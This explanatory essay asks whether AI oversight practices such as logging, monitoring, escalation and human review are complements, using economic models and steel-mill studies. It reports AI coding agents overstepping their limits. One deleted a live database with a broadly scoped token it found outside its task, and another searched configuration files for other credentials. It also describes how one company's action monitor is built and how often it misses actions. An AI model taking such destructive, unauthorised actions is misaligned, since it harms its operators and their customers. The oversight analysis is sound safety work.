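# Are AI Oversight Practices Complements, and Is Partial Adoption Worse Than None?

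## What are AI oversight practices, and what would make them complements?

AI oversight practices are the routines a firm uses to track its AI agents and step in when one goes wrong. An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools over many steps to take actions such as running code or sending messages. There are four main practices. Logging means recording what an agent saw, reasoned and did. Monitoring means checking that record, usually with software or another model, and raising alerts. Escalation means passing a concern from a monitor, a person or the agent itself to someone with authority to act. In human review, a person examines an agent's action or output and approves, corrects or stops it.

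Firms often adopt some of these practices and leave out the rest. Whether such partial adoption is a sensible start or a waste of money depends on how the practices affect one another. Economists call two practices complements if each adds more when the other is present, and substitutes if each adds less. If the four are substitutes, a firm that can fund only one this year can pick the best and lose little by stopping there. If they are complements, that one may add almost nothing until the others are in place, and the firm might do better to wait until it can fund two together. A legislature that can pass only one requirement has the same problem on a larger scale, because a law that mandates logs also applies to firms that will never assign anyone to read them. A firm with one or two of the practices could even end up worse off than a firm with none.

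### A deletion that took nine seconds

PocketOS is a small company that makes reservation and payment software for car-rental firms. On 24 April 2026 its coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a staging environment, a test version of the software kept apart from live customers. According to heise online's *AI agent deletes data*, the agent hit a mismatch in login credentials and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. Deleting the volume required a token, a kind of digital key, and the agent found one elsewhere in the company's files. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it allowed any action on the account, including deletion. The volume held live data, and the whole episode lasted nine seconds.

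Railway did not delay the deletion. *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, written for the provider by Mahmoud Abdelwahab, explains that a deletion sent by a program ran immediately and could not be undone, whereas one made on Railway's dashboard could be cancelled within 48 hours. Railway later recovered the data and extended the 48-hour delay to deletions sent by programs. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports that the disruption lasted 30 hours.

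PocketOS had safety rules, which its founder, Jer Crane, said were part of the project's configuration. But an instruction to an agent is not an oversight practice, because it doesn't ensure that anyone checks whether the agent complies. Fortune (2025) reported a similar failure the year before, when an agent from the coding platform Replit wiped a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives during a declared freeze on changes. The problem also extends beyond software firms. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent that wiped a finished season from a production server.

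If PocketOS had kept a complete log and done nothing else, it would still have lost its database. But it would have a reliable record of the credential error, the search through the files, the token and the access it gave, and the fatal command, which would help with repairs. Without a log, people tend to ask the agent what happened. Crane did, and the agent produced a long apology saying it had "guessed instead of verifying". Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* cautions that such a system generates text from patterns in its training data and the current conversation, so the apology is weak evidence of what happened. Logs can also take a lot of reading. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, cite a system of five cooperating agents that exchanged 90 messages, totalling 7,230 words, to answer one trivia question about the birthplaces of American presidents.

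Monitoring spares people most of that reading. Before the PocketOS agent deleted the data, a monitor could have noticed that it had picked up a key from outside its task and was about to run a destructive command nobody had requested. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a monitor built for such cases. Before a risky command runs, a separate model reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's commentary, because Anthropic did not want the agent to be able to talk the monitor into a bad decision. In one incident from Anthropic's internal log that closely resembles the PocketOS case, an agent met an authentication error and began searching configuration files for other tokens. The monitor missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped, so it would probably have caught the PocketOS deletion. It also blocks what it flags, which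 is more than monitoring in the strict sense. If it had only raised alerts, the PocketOS database would have been gone before anyone read the message. A monitor also needs at least a live record of the agent's actions to check.

Escalation gets the alert to a person who can revoke the token or halt the agent. Anthropic's tool stops the agent and turns to the user after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session, and it ends the process if no user is present. Without an escalation route, the alert sits in a channel that nobody is responsible for. Even a good route needs time, and nine seconds is too short for any on-call engineer to respond. With Railway's new 48-hour delay, the same engineer receiving the same alert would very likely save the data. Delays and backups are not among the four practices, but they affect how much the practices help, and some owners rely on them alone.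 TechRepublic's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* describes how the owner of DataTalks.Club, a site with a course platform, responded when a coding agent deleted the site's production database. He added backups, daily restore tests and deletion protection, and changed nothing about the agent.

The remaining practice is human review. If Railway had held the deletion for approval, someone at PocketOS would have seen a request to delete a volume identified by a string of letters and digits. To refuse it, that person would have needed to know that the volume served live customers and that the agent was only supposed to be repairing a test environment. Both facts come from the record, or from an alert that draws on it. Passi and Singh make this point more generally about pause buttons, which don't help users who can't tell what the agent has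 done or when to press them. Without review, though, any action the monitor misses goes ahead.

### The inequality

A firm considering two practices has four options: neither, one, the other, or both. The table gives each option an invented value, in thousands of dollars a year, equal to the harm it prevents minus its cost.

| Practices in place | Monitoring and escalation, as complements | Automated blocking and human approval, as substitutes |
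|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| The first alone | 2 | 6 |
| The second alone | 1 | 5 |
| Both | 9 | 8 |

In the middle column, escalation is worth 1 to a firm without monitoring and 7 to a firm that has it. In the right-hand column, human approval is worth 5 by itself and only 2 on top of automated blocking. The general test compares sums. Two practices are complements if the value of having both plus the value of having neither is greater than the value of the first alone plus the value of the second alone:

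f(both) + f(neither) > f(first alone) + f(second alone)

Here f is the payoff function, the rule that gives each combination its value. The middle column passes, since 9 + 0 is more than 2 + 1. The right-hand column fails, since 8 + 0 is less than 6 + 5, and the reversed inequality is the definition of substitutes. If the two sides are equal, the practices simply add up. Moving one term across the sign gives the version closer to ordinary speech, in which the gain from adding the second practice is larger when the first is already there:

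f(both) − f(first alone) > f(second alone) − f(neither)

The relation is symmetric. If monitoring raises the value of escalation, escalation raises the value of monitoring by the same amount.

A payoff function is supermodular when all its inputs are complements. The Stanford economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, in *Complementarities and Systems* (1994), credit the theory of optimizing such functions to unpublished work by Donald Topkis and Arthur Veinott in the 1960s; Topkis published the first results in 1978. Milgrom and Roberts applied the idea to the practices of firms in *The Economics of Modern Manufacturing* (1990), and economists later tested it on data, famously from steel mills. The method does not require inputs to vary smoothly (differentiability) or returns to diminish (convexity). That suits oversight, where a firm often faces a yes-or-no choice, such as whether to have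 an escalation route.

Milgrom and Roberts also note that researchers can check supermodularity one pair of inputs at a time, holding the others fixed. Four practices make six pairs, and for each pair the other two practices can be present or absent in four ways, so the claim that all four are complements requires 24 inequalities to hold across sixteen combinations of practices. A factorial experiment, which tests every combination of measures to compare their joint and separate effects, would need sixteen arms to check all 24 inequalities. No known study has run one on these four practices.

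Data on one pair of practices, human approval and an automated check, suggest that they are substitutes. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study of 1,053 paid testers who used the company's coding agent in a test environment. Once in each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of a permission prompt. The testers refused 143 of these commands. The automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053, and the testers caught only 6 of those it missed, so the two together would have stopped 943. Human approval therefore stops 143 commands by itself but only 6 more when added to the check. If the payoff is the number of commands stopped, using both safeguards and using neither gives a total of 943 + 0, well below the 937 + 143 = 1,080 from using each alone. However, the figure of 943 combines two separate sets of decisions. No session had both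 safeguards in force, and people who know that software is also checking might read less carefully, or more. The testers were also not protecting their own projects.

The result is less surprising given that both safeguards inspect the same command at the same moment, so each would catch much of what the other catches. Monitoring and escalation, by contrast, are successive steps in one job. An alert prevents nothing until it reaches someone who can act, and that person can do little without an alert. So there is no reason to expect the same answer for all six pairs.

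Anthropic's engineers describe their check on an agent's actions as "complementary" to monitoring of the agent's written reasoning, because each can catch failures that the other misses. That is a good reason to have both, but it doesn't make them complements in the economist's sense. If two checks catch entirely different failures, their benefits simply add up, and a firm that adopts only one still gets the full value of that check.

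### Worse in net value, worse in harm

Monitoring and escalation are strong complements in the middle column of the table, but every entry there is zero or more, and a firm with only one of them is still better off than a firm with neither. Partial adoption is a mistake only if some entry falls below the value of doing nothing, which is a stronger condition than complementarity. In a 1994 essay, Milgrom and Roberts try to explain why foreign attempts to import single elements of Japanese business practice so often disappointed, and they warn that adopting only some features of a better system "may actually worsen performance". The essay is interpretive and has no formal model of the Japanese firm, so it supports the possibility but doesn't establish how common it is.

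Partial adoption can be "worse than none" in net value, meaning that benefit minus cost is lower than with no oversight, or in harm, meaning that more harm occurs than with no oversight. Suppose PocketOS had paid $20,000 a year for a monitoring tool whose alerts went to an inbox that nobody opened. The agent would still have deleted the same database in the same nine seconds, and the company would have lost an extra $20,000. Net value would be lower, although the harm may be unchanged. Now suppose that, because the tool was running, the company gave its agent access to live systems that it would otherwise have withheld, or its engineers stopped looking at commands they used to read. Deletions might then become more frequent than they were without the tool, which would increase the harm.

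The usual suspected cause in the second case is false assurance, where people trust oversight to catch more than it does. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, warn that poorly designed oversight can create an illusion of human control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do it. They add that overseers can also cause harm more directly, by introducing their own errors and biases. Neither warning is a measurement of harm compared with having no oversight.

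The distinction matters because a firm and a legislature may count different losses. When PocketOS lost its data, some of its clients could not find the records of people arriving to collect their cars. Those losses affect the company only to the extent that clients leave or sue, but a legislature should count them in full. It could therefore be reasonable to require an expensive practice that prevents such losses even if it reduces net value for the firm, but this reasoning would not justify a practice that increases harm.

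Recent work on human oversight tends to use the harm sense. Gaube and colleagues define oversight as people deliberately monitoring an AI system and intervening when necessary, and they judge its effectiveness by whether harms become less likely and less severe. They use "monitoring" to cover everything a person does to find out what the system is doing, including reading logs, not just software that raises alerts. To monitor successfully, the overseer must have the right information, notice the relevant part and interpret it correctly. Successful intervention requires someone with the authority and skill to act, and an action they can take in time. If each condition is necessary, the practices that supply them will tend to be complements, because improving one achieves little while another is missing.

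Passi and Singh reach a similar view from fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory. They argue that effective intervention depends heavily on how well users understand the agent and how far they can see and control its actions. They also observe that companies building agents tend to prioritize intervention, partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to add than a usable account of what the agent has done. If they are right, a common form of partial adoption lets people intervene but gives them little information for deciding when to do so.

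Treating a practice as simply present or absent is therefore a little risky. Milgrom and Roberts warned that reducing a choice to two options can leave out alternatives that would change the analysis, and this could easily happen with human review. Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *LAAF*, reviewed 122 studies of accountability for applications built on language models and found that researchers tend to invoke human oversight without stating who reviews, on what evidence and with what authority to overrule. Human review can mean an engineer who knows the system and can revoke a token, or a contractor who clicks "approve" on a string of digits. The value of adding a log or an alert could be quite different for each of them.

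## When is adopting some practices worse than adopting none?

Adopting a few oversight practices can be worse than adopting none for two reasons. First, the practices cost money but may prevent almost no harm until the rest are in place, which would lower net value. Second, a firm with a little oversight may trust its agents with riskier work, and harm rises if the added risk outweighs what the oversight catches. Neither outcome is guaranteed just because the practices are complements.

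### From two practices to four

With four practices it helps to write each combination as a string of ones and zeros, in the order logging, monitoring, escalation, human review. A firm with nothing is 0000, a firm with logging and monitoring is 1100, and a firm with everything is 1111, which makes sixteen strings in all. Any two strings have a "join", which contains every practice that appears in either, and a "meet", which contains only the practices that appear in both. Mathematicians call an ordered set with this property a lattice. Milgrom and Roberts define a payoff function f on a lattice as supermodular if, for every pair of combinations x and y,

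f(join of x and y) + f(meet of x and y) ≥ f(x) + f(y)

If one firm has logging and monitoring (1100) and another has monitoring and escalation (0110), their join is 1110 and their meet is 0100. The value of the three practices together plus the value of monitoring alone must therefore be at least the combined value of the two pairs. This is the two-practice inequality for logging and escalation, applied to firms that already have monitoring. Because the inequality uses "≥", it also holds for practices whose values simply add up. *Testing for complementarity and substitutability in the case of multiple practices* (Lokshin, Carree and Belderbos, 2007) excludes that case by requiring a strict inequality for at least one setting of the other practices.

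Their paper also shows how two practices can interact differently depending on what else a firm does. For the first two of four practices, the extra value of having both is

α₁₂ + α₁₂₃x₃ + α₁₂₄x₄ + α₁₂₃₄x₃x₄

where x₃ and x₄ equal 1 if the firm has the third and fourth practices and 0 if it does not. The first term is the extra value in a firm that has neither of them, and the other terms adjust it when one or both are present. Many studies estimate only the first kind of term. If two practices help each other only when the other two are in place, the first three terms are zero and the whole effect sits in the last one, where such a study would miss it.

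In *Contextuality Within Activity Systems and Sustainability of Competitive Advantage*, Porter and Siggelkow (2008) describe a clothing chain that gains more from daily deliveries when its shops also order daily, but only if the shops have a system that tracks sales as they happen. Without that system, nobody has the information to order daily, and neither practice makes the other more valuable. Monitoring and escalation could easily depend on logging in the same way.

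Even the right test is less reliable when the practices explain little of the variation in performance. Lokshin and colleagues ran it on simulated data sets, each with three practices and 1,000 observations. It identified the true relationship in 94% of cases when the practices explained about 90% of the variation, but in only 63% when they explained about 10%. Losses from AI agents depend on many things besides oversight, including luck, so a survey of firms would probably be closer to the second case.

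### Why complements can still pay one at a time

Suppose two practices are worth 0 if a firm has neither, 1 if it has only one, and 3 if it has both. They are complements, since 3 + 0 is more than 1 + 1, but adopting one is still better than adopting none.

Suppose those figures measure only the harm prevented, and each practice costs 1.2. The values become 0, −0.2, −0.2 and 0.6. The practices are as complementary as before, because both costs are subtracted from each side of the inequality, but either one alone is now worse than nothing. If each costs 2, the values are 0, −1, −1 and −1, and even the full set is worse than nothing. Separate costs therefore don't affect whether practices are complements, but they can determine whether partial adoption is worse than none. Porter and Siggelkow mention a real case like the second example, in which job rotation and self-managed teams helped each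 other but had no significant joint effect on productivity, because each lowered it directly.

The reverse inference works for two practices. If each alone is worse than none, but both together are better than none, they must be complements. If having neither is worth zero, each practice alone has a negative value and both together have a positive value. The value of both plus the value of neither is then greater than the sum of the two single values, so the inequality holds.

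With more than two practices, the inference is weaker. If each practice alone does worse than none and the full set does better, there must be complementarity somewhere in the set, because the joint effect exceeds the sum of the separate effects. But some pairs may still be substitutes.

### Oversight as a chain

Michael Kremer's *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (1993) presents the best-known model of work in which every step has to succeed. The model is named after the seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of other components. In the model, a product goes through several tasks, and a worker's skill is the share of the product's value that survives the task on average. A skill of 0.95 can describe someone who ruins one item in twenty or someone who takes 5% off the value of every item. Mistakes are independent, so expected output is proportional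 to all the skill levels multiplied together. Better work on one task therefore raises the value of better work on the others, which makes the tasks complements. Kremer also assumes that a firm can't replace one good worker with two mediocre ones.

Oversight has the same structure if an action has to pass through all four practices before anyone stops it. Suppose the log captures 90% of harmful actions, the monitor flags 80% of those, escalation gets 90% of the alerts to the right person in time, and that person stops 80% of the actions they examine. These rates are invented, but they give a sense of scale. The share of harm averted is

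0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.8 ≈ 0.52

Each practice looks fairly reliable by itself, but the four together still let through almost half the harm. If a firm leaves out any one of them, that practice's rate is zero, so the product of the four rates is also zero and the remaining three practices avert no harm.

Suppose the firm expects $500,000 of harm a year without oversight, and each practice costs $20,000. The middle column of the table gives the net value of each number of practices in this strict chain, where a missing practice means certain failure. The right-hand column gives the net value if chance fills each gap 30% of the time, for instance because an engineer happens to look at the right screen.

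| Practices adopted | Net value in a strict chain | Net value if chance fills each gap 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $4,000 |
| Any one | −$20,000 | −$9,000 to −$8,000 |
| Any two | −$40,000 | −$11,000 to −$4,000 |
| Any three | −$60,000 | $26,000 to $37,000 |
| All four | $179,000 | $179,000 |

In the strict chain, fourteen of the fifteen possible combinations of the four practices lose money. Only adopting all four produces a gain, and adopting three loses the most. These are losses in net value only, because harm stays at $500,000 until all four practices are in place. With the 30% fallback, adopting one or two practices is still worse than adopting none, but adopting three is better. Whether partial adoption is worse than none therefore depends heavily on what happens when a practice is missing, which firms rarely measure. PocketOS had no working oversight chain but still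 got its data back, thanks to its cloud provider.

A firm that has all four practices can use the same formula to decide what to improve. Raising the monitor's rate from 0.8 to 0.9 lifts the share of harm averted from 52% to 58.3%. Raising the log's rate from 0.9 to 1 lifts it only to 57.6%. In a chain, an improvement of a given size always helps most at the least reliable link. This is a standard result in reliability engineering, and *Operation comfort vs. the importance of system components* (2021) works through it for a system of three parts.

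Kremer adds a variant in which tasks are done in sequence and a mistake destroys all the earlier work. The most skilled workers then end up at the last stages, where a mistake destroys more. His example is Rembrandt, who painted the face and hands after his assistants had prepared the canvas and done most of the figure. The human reviewer in AI oversight is in a similar position, because a careless approval wastes the log, the alert and the escalation that led to it.

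The model's main weakness is that it treats the rates as fixed. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires, so that each additional escalation makes careless approval a little more likely. In that paper's model, safety peaks at an escalation rate below 100%, so a system that escalates more can be less safe. This result comes from a simulation on scored agent actions, not a study of people, but the mechanism is easy to add to the chain. If a firm raises escalation from 0.9 to 1 and the extra cases reduce the reviewer's rate from 0.8 to 0.7, the share of harm averted falls from 52% to 50%.

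### Oversight as parallel barriers

Safety specialists often use the Swiss cheese model proposed by James Reason instead. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* describes a hazard that meets a series of barriers, each with holes that open and close at random, and causes harm only when all the holes line up. Unlike a chain, which fails when any link breaks, this arrangement prevents harm as long as one barrier works. Engineers therefore call it parallel, even though the hazard meets the barriers one after another.

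Suppose two independent checks each catch 60% of harmful actions. Both miss 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of these actions, so together they catch 84%. Either check adds 60 percentage points on its own but only 24 when the other is already in place, so they are substitutes. A third such check would add fewer than 10 points.

This conclusion holds even if the checks aren't independent. If both catch exactly the same actions, the total stays at 60%. If they overlap as little as possible, it reaches 100%, which is still less than the 120% sum of their separate rates. Unless one check makes the other work better, two checks on the same action can't catch more together than the sum of what each catches alone, so they can't be complements in harm prevented.

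Real checks often miss the same cases more than they would if they were independent. In Anthropic's study of 1,053 dangerous commands, human testers refused about 14% overall. If their refusals had been independent of the automated check, they would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands it missed, but they caught only 6. One plausible reason is that the commands the automated check missed also looked harmless to the testers. Management decisions can also weaken several checks at once. Cutting staff, for example, could weaken every check that relies on people. *How Metaphors of Organizational Accidents and Their Graphical Representations Can Guide* explains that Reason separated active failures, the mistakes of frontline workers, from latent ones, such as poor management decisions or flawed design.

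Partial adoption is much safer with parallel barriers than with a strict chain, where only the full set can be worth its cost. Each parallel barrier prevents some harm whether or not the others exist, and a barrier prevents more harm if it is installed first than if it is added later. A single barrier may still cost more than it is worth. But if the full set is better than nothing, at least one barrier must be better than nothing by itself, because the joint gain can't exceed the sum of the separate gains.

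The advice on what to improve also reverses, from the weakest part in a chain to the strongest among parallel barriers. If one check catches 60% and another catches 80%, an extra percentage point on the better check helps twice as much as one on the weaker check, because it applies to the 40% of actions that the weaker check misses, while a point on the weaker check applies to the 20% that the better one misses. *Component Importance Based on Dependence Measures* (2016) proves a version of both rules for a measure of importance based on information theory.

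A firm that mistakes a chain of practices for a set of independent barriers can badly overestimate its safety. If the four practices were independent barriers with the rates used earlier, harm would get past all of them 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.04% of the time. With the same rates, a chain lets harm through 48% of the time. A slide that shows logging, monitoring, escalation and review as four slices of cheese therefore implies less than a thousandth of the residual harm that the chain would allow.

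### Which arrangement fits the four practices?

The table below classifies the six pairs by what each practice needs in order to work.

| Pair | Likely arrangement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Logging and monitoring | Chain | A monitor has nothing to check without a record |
| Monitoring and escalation | Chain | An alert prevents nothing until it reaches someone who can act |
| Escalation and human review | Chain | An escalated case needs someone to examine and decide it |
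| Logging and human review | Mostly chain | A reviewer usually needs to know what the agent did, not just what it produced |
| Logging and escalation | Loose chain | A person can raise a concern without a log, but the recipient will struggle to assess it |
| Monitoring and human review | Chain or parallel | A reviewer may see only what the monitor flags, or may approve every action |

Recent writing on agents supports the chain for most of these pairs, though more by argument than by measurement. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that reviewers have little real control unless they have good evidence, enough time to study it, the authority to step in and some way to change what happens. Without these, approval is largely a formality. Logging supplies much of the evidence, and a good escalation route gives reviewers the authority and some of the time they need. *Engineering Reliable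 Coding Agents* (2026) adds that the route has to connect each flag to the agent's paused state and to human reviewers who make the final decision. The pause keeps the agent from doing damage before the reviewers decide.

Review depends less on logging when the agent's output is easy to judge by itself. An editor can reject a bad paragraph without knowing how the agent wrote it. But *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people can't reliably catch agents' errors by reviewing outputs alone, and need to assess what an agent is doing while it runs. An agent's final report can leave out that it deleted a file or used someone else's password.

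Monitoring and human review are the hardest pair to classify, because "human review" covers several jobs. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) notes that a person may approve a plan, confirm a transaction, watch a stream of actions or inspect the final result, and sees different information in each case. Someone who approves a high-level plan cannot catch an error in the details of a later command. If the person examines only flagged actions, the monitor and the reviewer form a chain. If the person approves every action and an automated check also blocks some, the two are parallel barriers, as in Anthropic's study. A firm can therefore change whether monitoring and review are complements or substitutes by changing what the monitor and the reviewer each see.

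The answer may also depend on the outcome. *Complementarities in Innovation Policy* used European data on obstacles to innovation and found that the same policies could be complements for one of two goals, getting firms to innovate at all and getting them to innovate more, but not for the other. Oversight practices might likewise be complements in preventing sudden damage but substitutes in finding errors that develop slowly, because someone reading logs and someone reviewing finished work would both have weeks to notice the same problem.

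Real systems often mix the two arrangements. A firm that already keeps logs and has a reviewer on duty might consider adding two independent monitors, which each flag 60% of harmful actions, and an escalation route that always works. Without any of these additions it expects harm of 10, and each addition costs 1. Any one addition alone has a net value of −1, one monitor with the route has a net value of 4, and all three have a net value of 5.4. The full set is best, but the two monitors are still substitutes, because once the route exists, the first monitor adds 5 and the second adds only 1.4.

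Some writers on AI governance have simply assumed a multiplicative structure. Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2026), in *Responsible AI*, propose that a firm's governance effectiveness is

G_S^α × G_P^β × G_R^γ × (1 + δ × G_S × G_P × G_R)

Here G_S stands for structural practices such as ethics boards, G_P for procedural ones such as audits, and G_R for relational ones such as training. With positive exponents, a firm with none of one kind scores zero, however much it has of the others. The last bracket adds a bonus for having all three. Twelve experts rated the wider framework favourably, but the paper has no data on whether the formula is right and leaves testing it to future research. The paper also has a formula for risk, which multiplies together the shares of risk that each governance mechanism fails to remove, as one would for parallel barriers. A firm gains nothing from audits alone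 under the effectiveness formula, but under the risk formula it gains more from its first mechanism than from any equally good one it adds later.

### When harm itself rises

In both models, a useless practice wastes money at worst. Oversight can increase harm only if it changes something else, and the simplest possibility is how much the firm uses its agents.

Suppose a firm suffers harm H a year without oversight. It then adopts practices that catch a share p of the harm, and it expands its risky use of agents by a share g. Harm becomes (1 + g)(1 − p)H, which is more than H if (1 + g)(1 − p) is more than 1. Rearranging gives the condition

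g > p / (1 − p)

If the practices catch 10% of harm, the threshold is 0.1/0.9, or about 11%. A firm that gives its agents 12% more risky work because it has this oversight ends up with more harm than it started with. If the practices catch 52%, as in the full chain above, the threshold is 0.52/0.48, or about 108%, so the firm would have to more than double its risky use before harm rose. In a strict chain with a missing link, p is zero, so any expansion raises harm.

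Partial adoption is dangerous in this sense because it can combine a small p with a large g. A firm with a dashboard and an alert channel may feel about as safe as one with the full set of practices. Suppose it believes that its oversight catches 52% of harm, and it expands risky use until it expects the same total harm as before. Risky use will then rise by 108%. If the belief is correct, harm stays level, but any overestimate raises it. If the practices actually catch only 10%, harm rises by about 88%, and if they catch nothing, it more than doubles.

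The calculation assumes that new uses are as risky as old ones. They are often riskier, because a firm that trusts its oversight may move agents from test systems to live ones. If each unit of new use carries three times the harm of the old, the thresholds fall to about 4% and 36%. But a firm may adopt oversight because it has already decided to expand. The expansion would then have happened anyway, and the oversight reduces the harm from it. So g includes only the growth that oversight causes, which the condition doesn't predict.

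A firm could rationally accept a g above the threshold, because extra use of agents usually earns it something and customers may bear much of the loss.

### Why step-by-step improvement can stall

Most firms would try one practice, look at the results and decide whether to add more, rather than choose between none and four at the outset. According to Ennen and Richter (2009), in *The Whole Is More Than the Sum of Its Parts*, traditional economics assumes conditions under which this method finds the best arrangement: choices come in arbitrarily small amounts and returns diminish smoothly, so a manager can keep adjusting until nothing improves. A yes-or-no choice about an escalation route meets neither condition.

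Milgrom and Roberts show that with complements a firm can reach a local peak, where any single change makes things worse although a larger change would make them much better. The strict chain has two local peaks, one at no practices and one at all four. A firm with no practices loses $20,000 by adding any one, and another $20,000 by adding a second. Only a firm that already has three gains from adding another, and it gains about $239,000. One change at a time, a firm with one or two practices can improve its accounts only by dropping a practice.

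The same authors use this to explain why reforms fail even when managers understand what has to change. Coordinating many changes at once is difficult, so firms usually make them piecemeal. Performance gets worse at first, people reconsider the plan, and the firm abandons it before the changes can work together. An oversight programme could easily fail the same way. A company might buy a logging system in the first year, find that incidents are as frequent as before, and cut the budget for the monitor.

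Porter and Siggelkow describe simulations, known as NK models, that suggest how the problem grows as practices become more interdependent. A firm makes N yes-or-no choices, and the contribution of each depends on K of the others. When K is zero, there is one peak, and a firm that improves one choice at a time will reach it. As K grows, there are more peaks, and the chance of reaching the highest one falls sharply. In a strict oversight chain, every practice depends on the other three, so K is 3, the maximum. But the simulations draw contributions at random and mix complements with substitutes, so they don't show how often a chain of complements would trap a firm.

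Complementarity can also help a firm once it begins adopting practices. If one practice gets cheaper, the best level of every other practice stays the same or rises, because each is worth more when the firm uses more of the cheaper one. A large fall in the price of monitoring software could therefore make escalation and review worth paying for too. The opposite happens with substitutes, so a cheap automated block makes human approval less worthwhile.

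The usual remedy for a local peak is to coordinate the change from above. *Complementaries in the Age of the App* (Klein, 2012) quotes Milgrom and Roberts, who argue that central direction may be important when complementarities are strong. They suggest that agreeing on the general direction can preserve most of the benefit, even if the details are imperfect. But they also warn that the people in charge may fail to recognize all the practices that matter. For example, a chief executive who funds logging, monitoring and review together but forgets escalation still ends up at −$60,000.

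Supporters of a practice can also use complementarity to excuse any failure. If a pilot of that practice alone shows no benefit, they can always blame the missing practices. They may be right, but a practice that never works would produce the same result. To tell the two apart, a firm needs to try the full set, perhaps with a single team's agents, and then remove one practice at a time. If the practices form a chain, removing any one should eliminate most of the benefit.

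## What do studies of bundled management practices show?

Nobody has run a trial comparing full, partial and no adoption of AI oversight practices, but economists have spent three decades comparing firms that adopted full sets of personnel practices with firms that adopted only a few. Firms with full sets usually do best. Firms with a few practices tend to do about as well as firms with none, or slightly better, and none of the best-known studies found that they produce less than firms with none. Almost all of this evidence comes from firms that chose their own practices, which makes it weaker than it looks.

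### Thirty-six steel lines

*The Effects of Human Resource Management Practices on Productivity* (Ichniowski, Shaw and Prennushi, 1997) compared 36 steel production lines at 17 companies. All the lines unrolled coils of thin steel, treated the strip and rolled it up again. Comparing lines that did the same job removed many of the reasons, other than management practices, why one might outperform another. Ichniowski and Shaw (1995) report in *Old Dogs and New Tricks* that they visited 45 of the roughly 60 such lines in the United States, spent one to three days on each visit, and interviewed managers, workers and union representatives. Thirty-six lines supplied operating records, which gave 2,190 monthly observations. The main outcome was uptime, the share of scheduled hours in which a line was running, which averaged 91.9%.

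The new practices covered seven areas: careful hiring, problem-solving teams, job rotation, incentive pay, information sharing, training and job security. Economists had reasons to expect these practices to be complements. Workers often know things about a line that managers don't, but they may keep quiet if a good suggestion could lead to a colleague losing their job, so teams should produce more ideas where jobs are secure. People paid group bonuses are tempted to let others do the work, and careful hiring and regular meetings make that less likely.

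To define the bundles, the researchers recorded 26 features of each line's personnel policy and combined them into a single score, from −1 for the least innovative lines to 1 for the most. They split the lines into four groups at natural gaps in the scores. Other ways of combining the features produced nearly the same groups. The table shows how much better each group ran than the traditional lines, after adjusting for machinery, the age of the line, maintenance and the quality of the incoming steel.

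| Bundle | Contents | Lines in January 1992 | Extra uptime (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | None of the new practices | 6 | 0 |
| Communication | Information sharing or regular meetings, and teams with low participation | 15 | 2.4 |
| High teamwork | Many of the practices, usually with training and high participation in teams | 11 | 3.6 |
| Full | All of the practices | 4 | 6.2 |

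The gain from the full bundle is large compared with the standard deviation of monthly uptime, which was 4.4 points. Ichniowski and Shaw valued this gain at $172,980 a month for one line, after subtracting the direct costs of the practices. At the same value per point of uptime, the two partial bundles would bring in about $67,000 and $100,000 a month.

In an earlier version of the steel article with the same title, Ichniowski, Shaw and Prennushi (1995) concluded that adopting one new practice in isolation had no effect on productivity. By that result, adopting a single practice was no worse for productivity than adopting none, though the finding is sometimes taken as a warning against partial adoption. A mill that pays for training and gets no extra uptime loses the money, but its line runs as well as before.

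In January 1992, six lines had none of the practices and every other line had at least two, so the result for single practices probably depends more on statistical adjustment than on directly comparing lines with one practice to lines with none. A follow-up study of 41 American and Japanese lines, *The Effects of Human Resource Management Systems on Economic Performance* (Ichniowski and Shaw, 1999), found a similar pattern. American lines with only teams or information sharing did not see large improvements, which doesn't rule out small ones, while American lines that copied the full Japanese system matched the Japanese lines.

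In January 1992, 26 of the 36 steel lines had a partial bundle of practices. Both kinds of partial bundle outperformed the traditional system in the estimates, so the practices don't work like a strict chain, in which a partial bundle would bring no gain.

The evidence for complements depends partly on which estimates one uses. In the table, the first step up adds 2.4 points, the second 1.2 and the third 2.6, which is roughly what one might see if the practices' effects simply added up. Shaw (2004), in *The Human Resources Revolution*, gives the 1997 article's figures as 1.4%, 3.2% and 6.7%, so the steps there are 1.4, 1.8 and 3.5, a rising pattern that fits complements better. But each step involves a different number of practices, so neither series is conclusive.

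The estimate for the full bundle is the least secure, although it is the one people usually cite. No line switched to the full bundle during the study, so the researchers could only compare lines that had it with lines that did not, and only four had it in January 1992. For the partial bundles, they could compare the same line before and after it changed, and found almost the same gains as in the table.

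Ichniowski and Shaw argue in *Insider Econometrics* (2009) that the other lines would have gained just as much, but kept their older systems because changing was costly. The only older lines that adopted the innovative practices had shut down temporarily and restarted under new owners. This supports their argument about cost, but the new owners may also have made improvements that the researchers did not measure.

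A second steel study, *Opportunity Counts* by Boning, Ichniowski and Shaw, looked at a single pair of practices on 34 lines in minimills, which melt scrap and roll it into bars and beams. Problem-solving teams made group incentive pay more effective, and mills adopted teams only where they already had incentive pay. The gain was larger on lines that made complicated products. All of the lines with the most complex products had teams, compared with 23% of those with the simplest, where workers had fewer problems to solve. The benefit of combining the two practices can therefore differ greatly between plants that look similar from outside.

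### What the reviews found

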